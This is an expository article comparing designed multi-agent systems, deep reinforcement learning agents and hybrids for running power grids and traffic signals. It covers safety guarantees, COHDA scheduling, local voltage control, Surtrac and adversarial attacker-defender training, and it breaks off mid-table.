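# Designed agent systems, learning agents and hybrids in critical infrastructure: guarantees versus learned resilience

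## Agents that run infrastructure, and what a guarantee means

Critical infrastructure consists of the physical and computer systems on which a country's economy, health and safety depend, such as power grids, railways, water supply, telecommunications and road traffic. Control room operators run these networks with extensive software, and engineers have long tried to hand parts of the work to agents. An agent here is a program that repeatedly reads measurements from its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out, without waiting for anyone to ask. Most such programs are very different from chatbots. *GridAnchor* (2026) notes that multi-agent systems have a long history in power engineering.

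In a designed agent system, engineers write the rules by which several agents coordinate, so that they can prove or check properties of the whole system. A learning agent gets its behaviour from training, here by deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. A hybrid combines a learned part with designed rules, checks or controllers. Supporters of these approaches disagree mostly about rare and harmful events, such as the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what the agents control, how the learning agents learn, and exactly what engineers have proved when they claim a guarantee.

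### What an agent senses, decides and does

A power grid consists of buses, the nodes where generators and consumers connect, and the lines and transformers between them. Its operators must keep several quantities within limits at all times. Frequency is shared across the whole grid and is nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. It falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Voltage can differ from bus to bus. Engineers state it "per unit" (pu), as a fraction of its nominal value, and *Imitation Game* (Veith, Logemann and colleagues, 2024) uses a permitted band of 0.90 to 1.10 pu. Operators usually control voltage with reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that swings back and forth between source and load without doing any work. Injecting reactive power at a bus raises the voltage there, and drawing it lowers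 the voltage.

Operators must also limit the load on each line. Current heats a line and makes it sag, and protection equipment disconnects a line that carries too much for too long. Its power then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, so a local fault can grow into a blackout. Operators therefore follow the N-1 security rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single component. They check the grid as it is (N-0) and then with each line, transformer and generator removed in turn. A grid with a thousand components has a thousand of these extra cases. Checking every pair of losses would take almost half a million, which is one reason the rule covers only single losses. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) gives a learning agent the task of keeping the grid N-1 secure and lets it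 act either preventively, before anything exceeds a limit, or correctively, afterwards.

The review *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Smart Grids* (2026) lists what such an agent can read: the telemetry that control rooms already collect, synchronised measurements of voltage and current, smart-meter data, forecasts, market prices and intrusion alarms. The agent can act through switches, tap changers (which alter a transformer's ratio and so the voltage), the set-points of generators and batteries, and market bids. When a line is about to overload, an operator or an agent can switch lines to reroute the power, shift generation from one plant to another, throttle wind and solar plants, or in the worst case cut off consumers. Conventional optimisation programs can search for the best mix of these measures, but *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi,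 Losapio and colleagues, 2024) points out that they may be too slow with so many combinations. In a massive disruption, control-room staff have only seconds to decide, according to the University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces*. For now, most AI in power systems only advises, by forecasting and classifying, and conventional controllers make the final decision.

One reason to use many agents instead of one is the number of devices to control. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries within a decade, and the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project considers it infeasible to dispatch them centrally, since neither the computation nor the communication would keep up. Generation has also spread out, and the *Power Systems Intelligence* group at OFFIS, a German computing institute, concludes that control should too. Railways are similar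 in scale and layout. Regional centres supervise the Swiss network, which has more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and a single broken-down train can force a chain of changes elsewhere. The drawback of spreading control is that each agent observes only its own part of the system and has to rely on messages for the rest.

### How a learning agent learns

Reinforcement learning models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, so a rule written by an engineer is also a policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In deep reinforcement learning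 (DRL), the weights of a neural network encode the policy.

In the voltage task of Veith and colleagues, the state is the voltages at all buses, and an action sets the reactive power that each controlled device injects or draws. A simple reward here would be the negative sum of the absolute differences between each voltage and 1 pu. This reward is the agent's only information about its goal. If the programmer forgets the absolute value and writes the negative sum of (V − 1), the agent gets a higher reward by pushing every voltage below 1 pu.

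That description assumes the agent sees the whole state, but an agent in a large network sees only part of it. For teams, Mussi and colleagues use a more general model in which each agent receives only local observations, picks its action without knowing what the others observed or chose, and shares one reward with all the others.

Agents are mostly trained in simulators, such as Grid2Op for power grids and Flatland for railways, because they need thousands of steps and learn by trial and error, including harmful actions. The purely learning agent in *Imitation Game*, for example, broke grid rules while exploring and knocked simulated buses out of service. An agent trained this way experiences only the conditions that the simulator's builders included. If it later meets different conditions, the difference is called distribution shift. Even without such a shift, a good score in simulation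 alone cannot show whether an agent has learned a sensible strategy or was lucky in an easy setup. The University of Oldenburg acknowledges this on its page about *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, a method that pits attacker and defender agents against each other, which Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name.

### What a guarantee covers

Write S for the safe set, meaning all states of the system in which every quantity is within its limits, and D for a set of disturbances. A guarantee of safety is then a proved statement of this form:

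For every disturbance d in D, the system stays in S.

D stands for the assumed conditions. It has to include storms and faults, as well as what the engineer assumed about the physics of the grid and about how late messages between agents arrive and how many go missing.

A small example shows how such a proof works and where it stops. The designed half of the agent in *Imitation Game* is a simple voltage controller with the rule

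q(t+1) = clip( q(t) − k · (V(t) − 1) )

where q is the device's reactive power, k is a step size, and "clip" cuts the result back to what the device can deliver. Now imagine one such device, idle at the start, on a single bus with voltage V = 1 + Xq + d. X is the strength with which reactive power moves the voltage, and d is a constant push from outside, say from solar panels at noon. As long as the device is not at its limit, each step multiplies the deviation V − 1 by (1 − kX). At the limit, the new deviation lands somewhere between the old one and that product. So if kX lies between 0 and 2, the deviation never grows, and a voltage that starts within 0.10 of nominal stays within 0.10. This is a complete guarantee. S is the band from 0.90 to 1.10, and D contains every constant push of at most 0.10, on a grid where kX is between 0 and 2.

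Outside D, the voltage can leave the band. Suppose kX is 1.5 and the device can shift the voltage by at most 0.06. A push of 0.12 raises the voltage to 1.12, outside the band, and one step later the rule brings it back to 1.06. After a push of 0.20, the device can only bring the voltage down to 1.14, where it stays. Even a push of 0.01 can take the voltage out of the band if one of two identical parallel lines feeding the bus is lost, because X doubles and kX becomes 3. Each step then flips the sign of the deviation and doubles its size until the device hits its limits, after which the controller itself drives the voltage back and forth between 0.89 and 1.13.

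The theorem remains true throughout. It has the form "if the disturbance is in D, then the system stays in S", so it doesn't establish whether the system stays in S when the disturbance is outside D. The engineer can widen D by halving the step size, which keeps kX at 1.5 even without the second line, so the same proof covers the grid with or without that line. Widening D much further makes correction slower when both lines are in service, as they are on many days. To cover an X eight times the original, the step size has to fall below a sixth of what it was, and each step then removes less than a quarter of a small deviation on those days, instead of half. Operators of whole grids make a similar trade-off. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* describes the conservative margins on which they rely, including backup plants that run continuously below full output.

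### Kinds of guarantee

Guarantees also differ in which requirements they cover inside D. Engineers divide requirements into safety ("nothing bad ever happens") and liveness ("something good eventually happens"). *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Veith, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a textbook example in which two trains approach a single-track bridge from opposite ends. The safety requirement is that they are never on the bridge together. Signals that stay red forever satisfy this requirement, but they also stop either train from crossing. A separate liveness requirement, that a train eventually enters the bridge, is needed to rule this out.

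Guarantees for agents in a network often concern four properties. Termination means that the agents eventually stop exchanging messages. Convergence means that their values settle, though not necessarily on the best plan. Stability means that after a small push the system returns close to its operating point instead of drifting off or oscillating. Constraint satisfaction means that the system never leaves S. Proving one of these properties does not prove the others. COHDA, a method by which agents negotiate generation and consumption schedules, is a heuristic, so a negotiation can finish without producing the best schedule. In the one-bus grid, the controller is stable and converges after a push of 0.12, but the voltage breaks its limit at the first step.

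Engineers can sometimes use a program called a model checker to check a safety requirement. They write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold always or eventually, and the program checks it against the possible behaviours of a model of the system. A single behaviour that violates the requirement, called a counterexample, is enough to show that the model doesn't meet it.

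A probabilistic guarantee states that if disturbances follow a given probability distribution, the system stays in S with a probability of at least, for example, 99.9 percent. Such a guarantee can also be proved mathematically, but it allows some failures, unlike one that holds for every d in D. Its percentage is only as reliable as the assumed distribution, and an event that the distribution gives zero probability does not lower the figure. Veith and colleagues remark that being correct 98 percent of the time is not enough for a program built from a formal specification. A controller that made a decision every five minutes with that accuracy would err about six times a day.

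### Three kinds of surprise

People on every side of the dispute speak of "unforeseen" events, and they do not all mean the same thing.

The guarantee covers a known event even when it comes at an unexpected time. If a line trips on a quiet Sunday morning, for example, the event is still inside D, and N-1 security exists for cases like it.

A known kind of event can also be larger than expected. A storm might take out five lines when the planners had allowed for one, or the push on the one-bus grid might be 0.20 when D ends at 0.10. The guarantee then no longer holds, but the model can still represent the event, so engineers can at least simulate such cases in advance and see how fast conditions worsen.

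An unknown unknown is an event that the designers neither modelled nor listed as a possibility, so no value of d represents it. The lost parallel line would be a modest example if the designer had treated X as a constant. Dependence on other networks creates more of these events. *On Critical Infrastructures, Their Security and Resilience* (Rieger and Manic, 2018) reports that three major oil pipelines lost their electricity supply during Hurricane Katrina, and 1.4 million barrels a day stopped flowing. A model of only pumps and pipes cannot represent a failure that begins in the power grid.

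Whether an event is an unknown unknown depends on who wrote the list of anticipated events, and when. Once a new kind of cyberattack has happened and analysts have documented it, it is a known kind. The 2015 and 2016 attacks on the Ukrainian power grid belong on any list engineers write today.

For a learning agent, the range of situations in its training corresponds roughly to D, but training alone proves nothing about the policy, inside or outside that range.

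### Robustness, resilience and the three positions

Robustness means maintaining performance under disturbances that the designers allowed for. Resilience means limiting the loss of performance and recovering after a disturbance, including one they did not allow for. In the one-bus grid, the voltage staying within its band under a push of 0.10 shows robustness, and its return from 1.12 to 1.06 shows a little resilience. Definitions of resilience vary by field. For control systems, Rieger and Manic define it as a system's ability to keep track of its own state and maintain an acceptable level of normal operation under disturbances, including unexpected and malicious ones.

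The supposed trade-off is between guarantees and adaptability. The more tightly engineers fix the agents' behaviour beforehand, the more they can prove about it, but the less the agents can do in situations the rules don't cover. A learning agent may find a response that its designers didn't specify, but no one can predict what that response will be.

Supporters of designed agent systems hold that, in the words of AI Frontiers, "probably safe" is not good enough for a power grid. The University of Oxford project reports that the lack of safety guarantees has kept multi-agent reinforcement learning out of industrial use. In support of learning agents, Veith, Wellßow and Uslar (2023) argue in *Learning new attack vectors from misuse cases with deep reinforcement learning* that grids have become too complex for anyone to guarantee their robustness beforehand. The remaining option is resilience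 at run time, especially against unknown unknowns. Supporters of hybrids expect to get both guarantees and resilience. The University of Oldenburg's *Using AI to operate critical infrastructure autonomously* announces an architecture with one part that learns and another that follows clearly defined rules, which is meant to use knowledge no human has while guaranteeing safe behaviour. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), similarly combines learning with a shield, a component that uses a model of the system to block unsafe actions at run time.

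## The case for designed agent systems

Supporters of designed agent systems argue that because people wrote the rules, an engineer can state before installation what the agents will do, prove part of it, and later check a log of their actions against the rules. If something goes wrong because a rule was wrong or the grid differed from its description, the engineer can trace the error to whoever wrote the rule or supplied the description. A neural network's weights come from training, and no engineer chooses them individually. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Smart Grids* still lists formal verification among the open challenges for AI agents that act autonomously on the grid.

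Engineers who design agent systems for a network on which a whole country depends want proof of correctness before they consider performance. In *Design, Analysis and Evaluation of Control Algorithms for Applications in Smart Grids*, Hinrichs and Sonnenschein (2015) follow this order. They start with two yes-or-no questions, whether every solution is valid and whether the algorithm always finishes. Ideally the algorithm is also self-stabilising, meaning that it reaches a valid result from any starting state, because a fault can leave devices in unknown states. Solution quality, message traffic and behaviour under delays come afterwards, and most of these can be assessed by simulation. Simulation can't prove correctness, because no number of successful runs rules out one that never ends.

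Auditing is already routine in some designed systems. SCATS, an adaptive traffic-signal system that the government of New South Wales began in the early 1970s, runs at more than 65,000 intersections, according to its brochure. It records every manual intervention and every change users make to data and signal plans.

### How energy devices agree on a schedule

COHDA, short for Combinatorial Optimization Heuristic for Distributed Agents, coordinates a virtual power plant, which is a group of small generators, batteries and flexible consumers that trade power as if they were one plant. The group has promised a power profile, for example one value for each quarter-hour of a day. Each device has an agent with a list of schedules the device could run. Every agent has to pick one schedule so that the sum of the chosen schedules comes as close as possible to the promised profile. The agents share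 their choices but keep their lists private.

Each agent's working memory contains the target, the latest known choices of all the agents, and the best joint plan so far. Stark, Frost and Nebel-Wenner (2024), in *Distributed Multi-objective Optimization in Cyber-Physical Energy Systems*, describe what an agent does when a neighbour's memory arrives:

1. Receive. The agent updates its record of the others' choices. If the neighbour's plan includes more devices than its own, or scores better, the agent adopts that plan.
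2. Decide. The agent tries out its own schedules against the others' current choices. If one of them brings the total closer to the target than the best plan so far, the result becomes the new best plan.
3. Send. If anything in its memory has changed, the agent sends the memory to its neighbours. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Three generators have a combined target of 10 kW for a single time interval. A can produce 2 or 4 kW, B can produce 3 or 5, and C can produce 1 or 4. They start at 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 kW, which is 4 short. A switches first, to 4, which raises the total to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. B then switches to 5, and 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 meets the target. No agent can improve on that, so the messages stop.

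The agents must eventually stop, whatever the numbers. There are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the agents adopt a new plan only if it is strictly better than the old one. A discarded plan can therefore never return, so the agents can change plans at most seven times. The improvement must be strict because, if A also accepted equally good plans, it could alternate forever between 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, which both miss the target by 1 kW.

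The full proof must also handle agents that act at the same moment on outdated information. Hinrichs and Sonnenschein use a method called convergence stairs, a chain of statements that each become true after a finite time. At the first stair, the agents have a complete and valid plan. At the second, some agent has found a plan that no agent will improve. At the third, every agent has received this plan and stopped with it.

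Even if the agents are certain to finish in finite time, they may not finish before tomorrow's delivery. In Hinrichs and Sonnenschein's demonstration, 123 devices with 200 schedules each allow about 10^283 combinations, so counting combinations doesn't show that the agents will meet the deadline. To ensure that the group has at least one valid plan in time, they require a minimum computing speed and a maximum message delay. Every plan that an agent publishes after that is better than the last one it had, and an operator can end the negotiation at any point and still get a consistent plan.

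Convergence does not guarantee a good plan. If the three generators start at 2 + 3 + 1 again but C moves first, C switches to 4 and the total is 9. If either A or B then switched, the total would be 11, which is no closer to 10, so the negotiation ends 1 kW short although a perfect plan exists. The only difference from the earlier example is which agent moved first. In the larger demonstration, 111 heat pumps and 12 small combined heat and power plants had to draw a steady 100 kW for twelve hours. They reached 99.63 percent of the target, compared with 77.35 percent without coordination. Hinrichs and Sonnenschein offer this single simulated run, which had no random disturbances, only as a proof of concept.

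Suppose the agents have agreed on 4 + 5 + 1 and B's generator trips during delivery, leaving the group 5 kW short. The proof still holds because the negotiation did end with a valid plan. The theorem covers only lists and messages, and it represents B's generator as a list of options. Hinrichs and Sonnenschein assign such unexpected events to a separate process that reschedules during delivery. Here, that process could raise C to 4 kW, but A is already at its maximum, so the group would still be 2 kW short.

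### What happens to a proof when engineers change the system

Supporters also value proofs as a maintenance tool, because a proof identifies which changes to a system are dangerous. COHDA provides two examples.

Stark and colleagues extended it to several goals at once, such as cost and emissions. Each candidate is now a set of trade-offs, and agents score it by the volume between that set and a reference point. The usual method recalculates the reference point as the search goes on. But the convergence argument requires all agents to rank any two candidates the same way, regardless of the order in which they meet them. With a moving reference point, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, so the agents can keep cycling among them. Stark and colleagues therefore fixed the reference point at the start, which requires knowing the worst possible value of each goal beforehand.

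The other change was made for batteries, which have too many possible schedules for a fixed list. In *A Multi-Criteria Metaheuristic Algorithm for Distributed Optimization of Electric Energy Storage*, Schrage, Tiemann and Nieße (2022) let each battery's agent keep generating new schedules during the negotiation. Because the termination argument depends on a fixed list, they end each agent's search once its improvements become too slow, and keep the negotiation open until every search has ended. With this rule, the original proofs still apply. They recommend relaxing the rule in practice to avoid very long negotiations, but doing so gives up part of what the proofs cover.

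The proofs also don't cover every important property. *Self-organized scheduling of distributed energy resources*, which develops COHDA, proves convergence and termination but relies on simulations to assess robustness.

### A voltage rule that needs no messages

COHDA plans ahead, while voltage can change within seconds when a cloud passes over a street of solar panels. Coordinated control at that speed needs good communication links, which almost no local grid had when Zhu and Liu (2015), in *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power*, designed a method that works without any. Each device measures the voltage at its own bus and applies the rule from the one-bus example. With Zhu and Liu's d for the step size (k in that example), and leaving aside the device's limits, the rule is

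q(t+1) = q(t) − d(V(t) − 1)

Since V − 1 = Xq + w for a constant outside push w, each step again multiplies the error by (1 − dX), and the voltage settles only if 0 < dX < 2. With d = 1 and X = 0.5, the error halves at every step. If X is 2.5 instead, the factor is −1.5, and a voltage that starts at 1.02 moves to 0.97, 1.045 and 0.9325, then leaves the permitted band at 1.101. X comes from the lines between the bus and the substation, so it increases with distance along the line, and a device that works well near the substation can be unstable a few kilometres further out.

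On a real feeder (a line that supplies many buses), each device also changes its neighbours' voltages, so X becomes a matrix. Zhu and Liu proved that the devices settle if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from X and the step sizes is below 2. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one particular pattern of errors. With a single bus and no penalty for using reactive power, the condition is again dX < 2. The proof also covers devices at their limits, because limiting two values to the same range never moves them further apart.

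This condition is useful because an engineer can calculate it from line data before installing anything. For a simulated feeder with 16 buses, the upper limit it gives for the step-size setting is about 0.63. Zhu and Liu then ran the controllers on the full power-flow equations instead of the linear approximation used in the proof. The error oscillated when the setting was 0.6 but settled quickly when it was 0.3. This is good evidence that the approximation did little harm, at least on this feeder. Here too, the local rule settled short of the optimum, with a voltage error of about 0.055 over the whole feeder, compared with about 0.031 for a centralised benchmark.

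The same mathematics revealed a weakness in droop control, a widely recommended rule that sets reactive power in proportion to the present error, q(t+1) = −a(V(t) − 1), without building on the previous value. On the one-bus grid it converges only if aX is below 1, and the error that remains is w/(1 + aX), so it always removes less than half of the push. In *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks*, Zhou, Farivar and colleagues (2018) showed for a general class of such rules that aggressive settings hold the voltage better but are less likely to settle. They then derived rules that change reactive power in increments and converge under much looser conditions. In Zhu and Liu's test, droop control kept jumping between two operating points and never settled.

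### Traffic signals that schedule cars

The evidence for COHDA and for Zhu and Liu's rule comes from simulations, but Surtrac (Scalable Urban Traffic Control) has directed real traffic in Pittsburgh since 2012. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes a separate agent for each intersection, which runs on a small computer in the signal cabinet. The agent groups approaching vehicles into clusters, such as a waiting queue or a platoon. It then treats the intersection as a machine that processes one cluster at a time, and searches for the order with the least total delay. This search is much smaller than one through all possible signal sequences, so the agent can repeat it as often as once a second while looking two minutes ahead. It also sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic heading their way.

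Smith and colleagues do not prove a theorem about delays across the network. Neighbouring agents can keep changing their schedules in response to each other, as voltage devices do when their step is too large, and a separate mechanism damps this. The junction's safety depends on an older component, the ordinary signal controller, which still enforces the minimum and maximum length of each phase and the transitions between phases, whatever the scheduler requests.

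Smith and colleagues tested the first nine intersections by driving the twelve busiest routes with a GPS phone in March 2012, before the change, and again in June, after it. Travel time fell by 26 percent, waiting time by 41 percent and the number of stops by 31 percent, although traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June. The test was small, with three runs for each period of the day and one extra on a Friday, and the developers ran it themselves. Outside the midday period, only eight of the twelve routes improved. One of the nine intersections had previously run on a single fixed plan without coordination, so some of the gain may have come from replacing that plan.

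*Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014) found similar gains at nine more intersections. A comparison of traffic with Surtrac on and off along a corridor with 23 intersections gave more mixed results. With Surtrac on, vehicles stopped significantly less often and travel times were more reliable, but the gains in speed varied by street, direction and hour. Midday traffic slowed in one direction on one street. GCN (2022) reported that the city planned to equip close to 150 intersections.

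Pedestrians and cyclists noticed that they were waiting longer at corners while cars idled less. Carnegie Mellon University, where Surtrac originated, attributes this to cameras that mainly watch vehicles. The agents were minimising vehicle delay, exactly as their designers had specified. This counts against designed systems, because proving that agents meet their goal cannot correct a goal that leaves people out. Supporters can answer that the cause was easy to find, since the quantity the agents minimise is written down and anyone can see that it covers only vehicles.

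### The assumptions behind each guarantee

| | COHDA | Local voltage rule | Surtrac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The negotiation ends, and every device has a feasible schedule | Voltages settle | Signals keep to safe phase lengths and transitions |
| Model | Option lists are finite and correct, and all agents rank plans the same way | Voltage responds almost linearly to reactive power, X is known well enough, and the outside push stays constant while voltages settle | The limits stored in the signal controller suit the junction |
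| Messages | Every message arrives within a set time | None between devices, but each device needs a correct voltage reading | None for safety; good coordination needs forecasts from neighbours |
| Honest agents | Each agent reports its true choice and carries it out | Each device follows the rule | None for safety; good coordination needs neighbours that try to keep to their announced schedules |

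Engineers can weaken some of these assumptions by design. For instance, an agent has to know when all the others have finished, and lost messages make that difficult. *A Fault-Tolerant Distributed Termination Method for Distributed Optimization Algorithms* (2024) proposes that each agent keep a list of which agents have met their stopping criterion and pass it on. It proves that all agents stop within a fixed number of rounds after the last one meets its criterion. Surtrac handles missing data more informally. During an outage of less than about 20 seconds, an agent continues with recent data. After that, it estimates the missing traffic from the flow at its own stop line, and if the failure lasts, it can fall back on default phase lengths.

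Honest reporting is harder to ensure. If B reports 5 kW but delivers 3, the agents stop at what they think is 10 kW, and the grid receives 8. Schrage, Radler and Nieße (2025), in *Coordination of Electrical and Heating Resources by Self-Interested Agents*, build on COHDA for plant owners who also pursue their own profit. Each agent's score includes a penalty for missing the group's target, large enough to outweigh private gain when the miss is significant. This aligns the agents' interests only if the owners keep the penalty in their software. The voltage rule has a similar limitation. *Signal-Anticipation in Local Voltage Control in Distribution Systems* (2018) gives a convergence condition for devices that only react to the measured voltage, and treats devices that anticipate their own effect on it as a separate case.

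Supporters also treat such a table as a list of duties. The grid company is responsible for X, the telecoms provider for delivery times, and the owner of a device for the schedules it offers. After a failure, investigators can check each entry against the records. This works well when one assumption clearly failed, but less well when every party kept to its own entry and the table omitted the assumption that failed.

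### The reply to the charge of narrowness

Critics object that these guarantees hold only for events that someone anticipated. The simplest response is to account for more events and prove the guarantees again. Surtrac's scheduling works less well in heavy congestion, so *Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) adds measured queue lengths and gradually shifts the signals towards clearing queues. Surtrac also uses recent average turning proportions to forecast where vehicles will turn. *TuSeRACT* (2018) uses samples of possible turns instead, and significantly outperformed Surtrac on benchmark problems. In both cases the designers could identify the assumption that caused the problem and replace it.

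Robust methods look for a decision that is acceptable across a range of possible conditions. The three generators could use one by committing to 8 kW instead of 10, since any two of them can supply at least 8 if the third trips. This is N-1 security on a small scale, and the group gives up 2 kW of sales on every day when nothing goes wrong. *Distributed robust optimization for multi-agent systems with guaranteed finite-time convergence* (2023) proves that agents can together find a near-optimal robust plan in a finite number of steps. With very many agents, the basic stopping test needs an extremely small tolerance and far more iterations, so the paper adds a second test in which agents exchange information about their remaining error.

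An adaptive controller changes its own settings during operation, following a rule that engineers wrote. Zhu and Liu suggest that each device reduce its step size when it detects that its local voltage is oscillating. On the one-bus grid with X = 2.5 and d = 1, the voltage goes from 1.02 to 0.97. If the device halves d when it detects that the error has changed sign and grown, dX falls to 1.25, the error is multiplied by −0.25, and the next voltage is 1.0075. *Automatic Self-Adaptive Local Voltage Control Under Limited Reactive Power* (2022) develops this kind of self-adjusting control.

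This is the strongest part of the reply, because the device can respond without identifying why X has changed. A lost line, a rerouted feeder and a mistake in the grid company's records all produce the same oscillation, and halving the step works against each of them. A designed controller can therefore handle causes its designers didn't list, provided those causes act through a quantity they did list. It can't handle an event that acts in some other way. If a sensor were stuck at 1.00, for example, the device would register no error and do nothing, whatever the real voltage was.

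Designers handle whatever remains with a safe shutdown, a simple state that the system enters when it detects that its assumptions no longer hold. This suits railways well, because red signals stop the trains and a stopped train is usually safe, although the system loses liveness. Road signals can return to fixed timings. Power grids are the hardest case, because a generator that disconnects to protect itself leaves its load to the others, just as B did, and every protection device may work as designed during a cascade. Engineers therefore have to show that the rest of the grid can bear a shutdown before they call it safe, which requires another proof with its own assumptions.

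## The case for learning agents

Supporters of learning agents worry most about the assumptions that nobody thought to put in the table. Eric Veith, who leads the research group on Adversarial Resilience Learning in Oldenburg, argues that grids now contain many influences unknown to the people who built them, and that no one can write software prepared for every eventuality. According to the University of Oldenburg, excessive voltage made one power station after another disconnect in the Iberian blackout of April 2025, and generation in Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds.

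Veith's alternative is to specify the goal and let the agent learn how to reach it: "we just have to tell it what the desired state is." In a power grid, the agent receives a high reward when frequency and voltage are within their limits, and it learns when to start a power station, disconnect consumers or shift reactive power. *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) applies this approach to cascading failures, using an agent that either switches a line or leaves the network unchanged.

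The case for learning agents rests partly on the number of possible events. A grid with a thousand components can lose three of them in more than 166 million ways, and a cascade soon goes beyond three. The designers' task is easier than this count makes it look, since a single line of Zhu and Liu's voltage rule covers every possible voltage. But that rule has only one kind of action to use. Writing a rule is much harder when an event calls for switching, reactive power and disconnections together, in an order that depends on what has already failed.

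Interactions between networks make the task harder still. According to *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge* (Veith, Balduin and colleagues, 2020), analysts usually study the grid, its communications and its markets separately, so they can miss cases in which every quantity is within its limits but the whole system becomes unstable. Markets can cause harm without any break-in. In a badly designed local market, for example, participants who follow the rules could jointly create a voltage problem and then collect payment for solving it.

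### How attacker and defender train each other

Adversarial Resilience Learning (ARL) is the best-developed attempt to train an agent for such events. Veith and others began it in 2018 in Sebastian Lehnhoff's research group at OFFIS. They took the idea from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after playing countless games against a copy of itself. In ARL, the opponents are an attacker and a defender, and the board is a simulated power grid. Fischer and colleagues set out the method, which works as follows:

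1. Engineers build one simulated system and choose a measure of its performance, such as how close its voltages are to nominal.
2. They give each agent its own sensors and actuators. The agents may share some sensors, but in the original definition they share no actuators.
3. They give the agents opposed rewards. The defender's reward rises with the system's performance, and the attacker's rises as performance falls.
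4. The agents act, and the simulator calculates the next state from their combined actions.
5. Each agent reads its sensors, calculates its reward and adjusts the weights of its neural network. The cycle then returns to step 4.

Neither agent has any information about the other. If the attacker raises a voltage, the defender observes only the higher voltage, which a solar farm at noon could also cause. Veith, Balduin and colleagues designed it this way because an operator has to counter the deviation whatever caused it. The agents also have no labels for their sensors and actuators, so a transformer's tap changer may appear only as a whole number from 0 to 4.

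The opposed rewards can be very simple. Fischer and colleagues used a bell-shaped curve of this kind:

r = exp( −(x − 1)² / 2σ² ) − c

Here x is the average of the voltages that the agent observes, σ sets the width of the curve and c shifts it down. With σ = 0.05 and c = 0.607, the defender receives 0.39 when the average is 1.00 pu, 0 at 1.05 and −0.47 at 1.10. The attacker receives −r, so its reward is positive only when the average is more than 5 percent from nominal. Averaging can hide deviations in opposite directions. With one bus at 0.85 and another at 1.15, x is 1.00 and the defender receives the maximum reward, although both buses are outside the permitted band. A learning agent depends on how its goal is defined as much as Surtrac does.

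Supporters expect this contest to prepare the defender for events that no one listed. Once the defender can counter a strategy, the attacker has to find another, so the defender keeps facing new problems without anyone having to invent them. But the attacker can only cause disturbances that its actuators and the simulator allow. Although it may search these far more thoroughly than an engineer with a list, it can't discover that a grid failure stops an oil pipeline if the simulator contains no pipelines.

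Other groups also train grid agents against adversaries. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trained an existing agent for 100 rounds alone and then for 100 rounds against an adversary. The resulting agent had no blackouts in ten test episodes, while every other model had at least one. Ten episodes are too few to show how large the benefit is. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), the adversary only falsifies the agent's observations of the grid, within a fixed bound, whereas an ARL attacker changes the state of the grid.

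### What the early experiments showed

The first ARL experiment used a simulated grid with four generators, six transformers and six loads. The attacker controlled all the tap changers, the defender controlled all the generators and loads, and both saw every voltage. Late in the reported run, the attacker was ahead and had pushed voltages above 1.05 pu. Fischer and colleagues suspected that the order of moves contributed to the defender's loss, but they were not certain. They also noticed that an attacker training alone earned little reward for a long time, while an attacker and defender training against each other both improved from the start. They had no firm explanation for this either.

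Veith, Wenninghoff and Frost (2020), in *The Adversarial Resilience Learning Architecture for AI-based Modelling, Exploration, and Operation*, moved to a realistic city grid with 40 load nodes, two conventional power plants, five wind farms and many rooftop solar panels. In their game, the defender started with 10,000 coins and lost 20 when a transformer went offline and 10 when a line did. For a generator or load, the loss depended on its size and how long it was off. Both agents could control the loads and generators, since malicious software on a device doesn't necessarily lock out its owner, but only the defender could control the transformers.

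The attacker won coins in several rounds, and the defender's reward rose during training. The defender came to prefer particular generators and loads for its countermeasures, much as an experienced operator would. This is evidence that two agents can learn while interfering with each other, which was the purpose of the test. It is weaker evidence that the defender became good at running a grid, because its reward could also have risen if the attacker got worse. The results are averages over all the tournaments, and the experiment was a feasibility test without an extended benchmark.

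Fischer and colleagues state the aim of ARL almost as a guarantee. For every possible attacker, a well-designed system should have a defender that keeps performance above a failure threshold. A contest between two trained agents can neither prove nor refute this, because a stronger attacker or a stronger defender may exist.

### Starting from known attacks

An agent that starts with no knowledge spends much of its training on actions that an expert could have ruled out. The 2023 study by Veith and colleagues therefore starts the attacker from misuse cases, which are structured records of something that should not happen in a system, including who takes part, their goals and the steps they take. Security experts already write these, but each one covers only an attack that somebody has thought of.

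The study turns an incident record into an experiment in five steps. Experts collect what they know, fill in a standard template, draw a diagram of the participants and their actions, and export the template and diagram in a machine-readable format. A program then uses the export to generate the experiment file with its agents and their goals. Mistakes carry through the whole process, so if the template describes the incident wrongly, the agent learns the wrong behaviour.

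Veith and colleagues prepared two misuse cases, one about gaming a local energy market and one about voltage, and simulated the voltage case in detail. It concerned a published attack that exploits the way automatic voltage controllers react. The attacker had taken over solar plants at three buses of a benchmark grid. Zhu and Liu's voltage rule governed four other buses. The experiment had ten phases:

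| Phases | Attacker | Sunshine |
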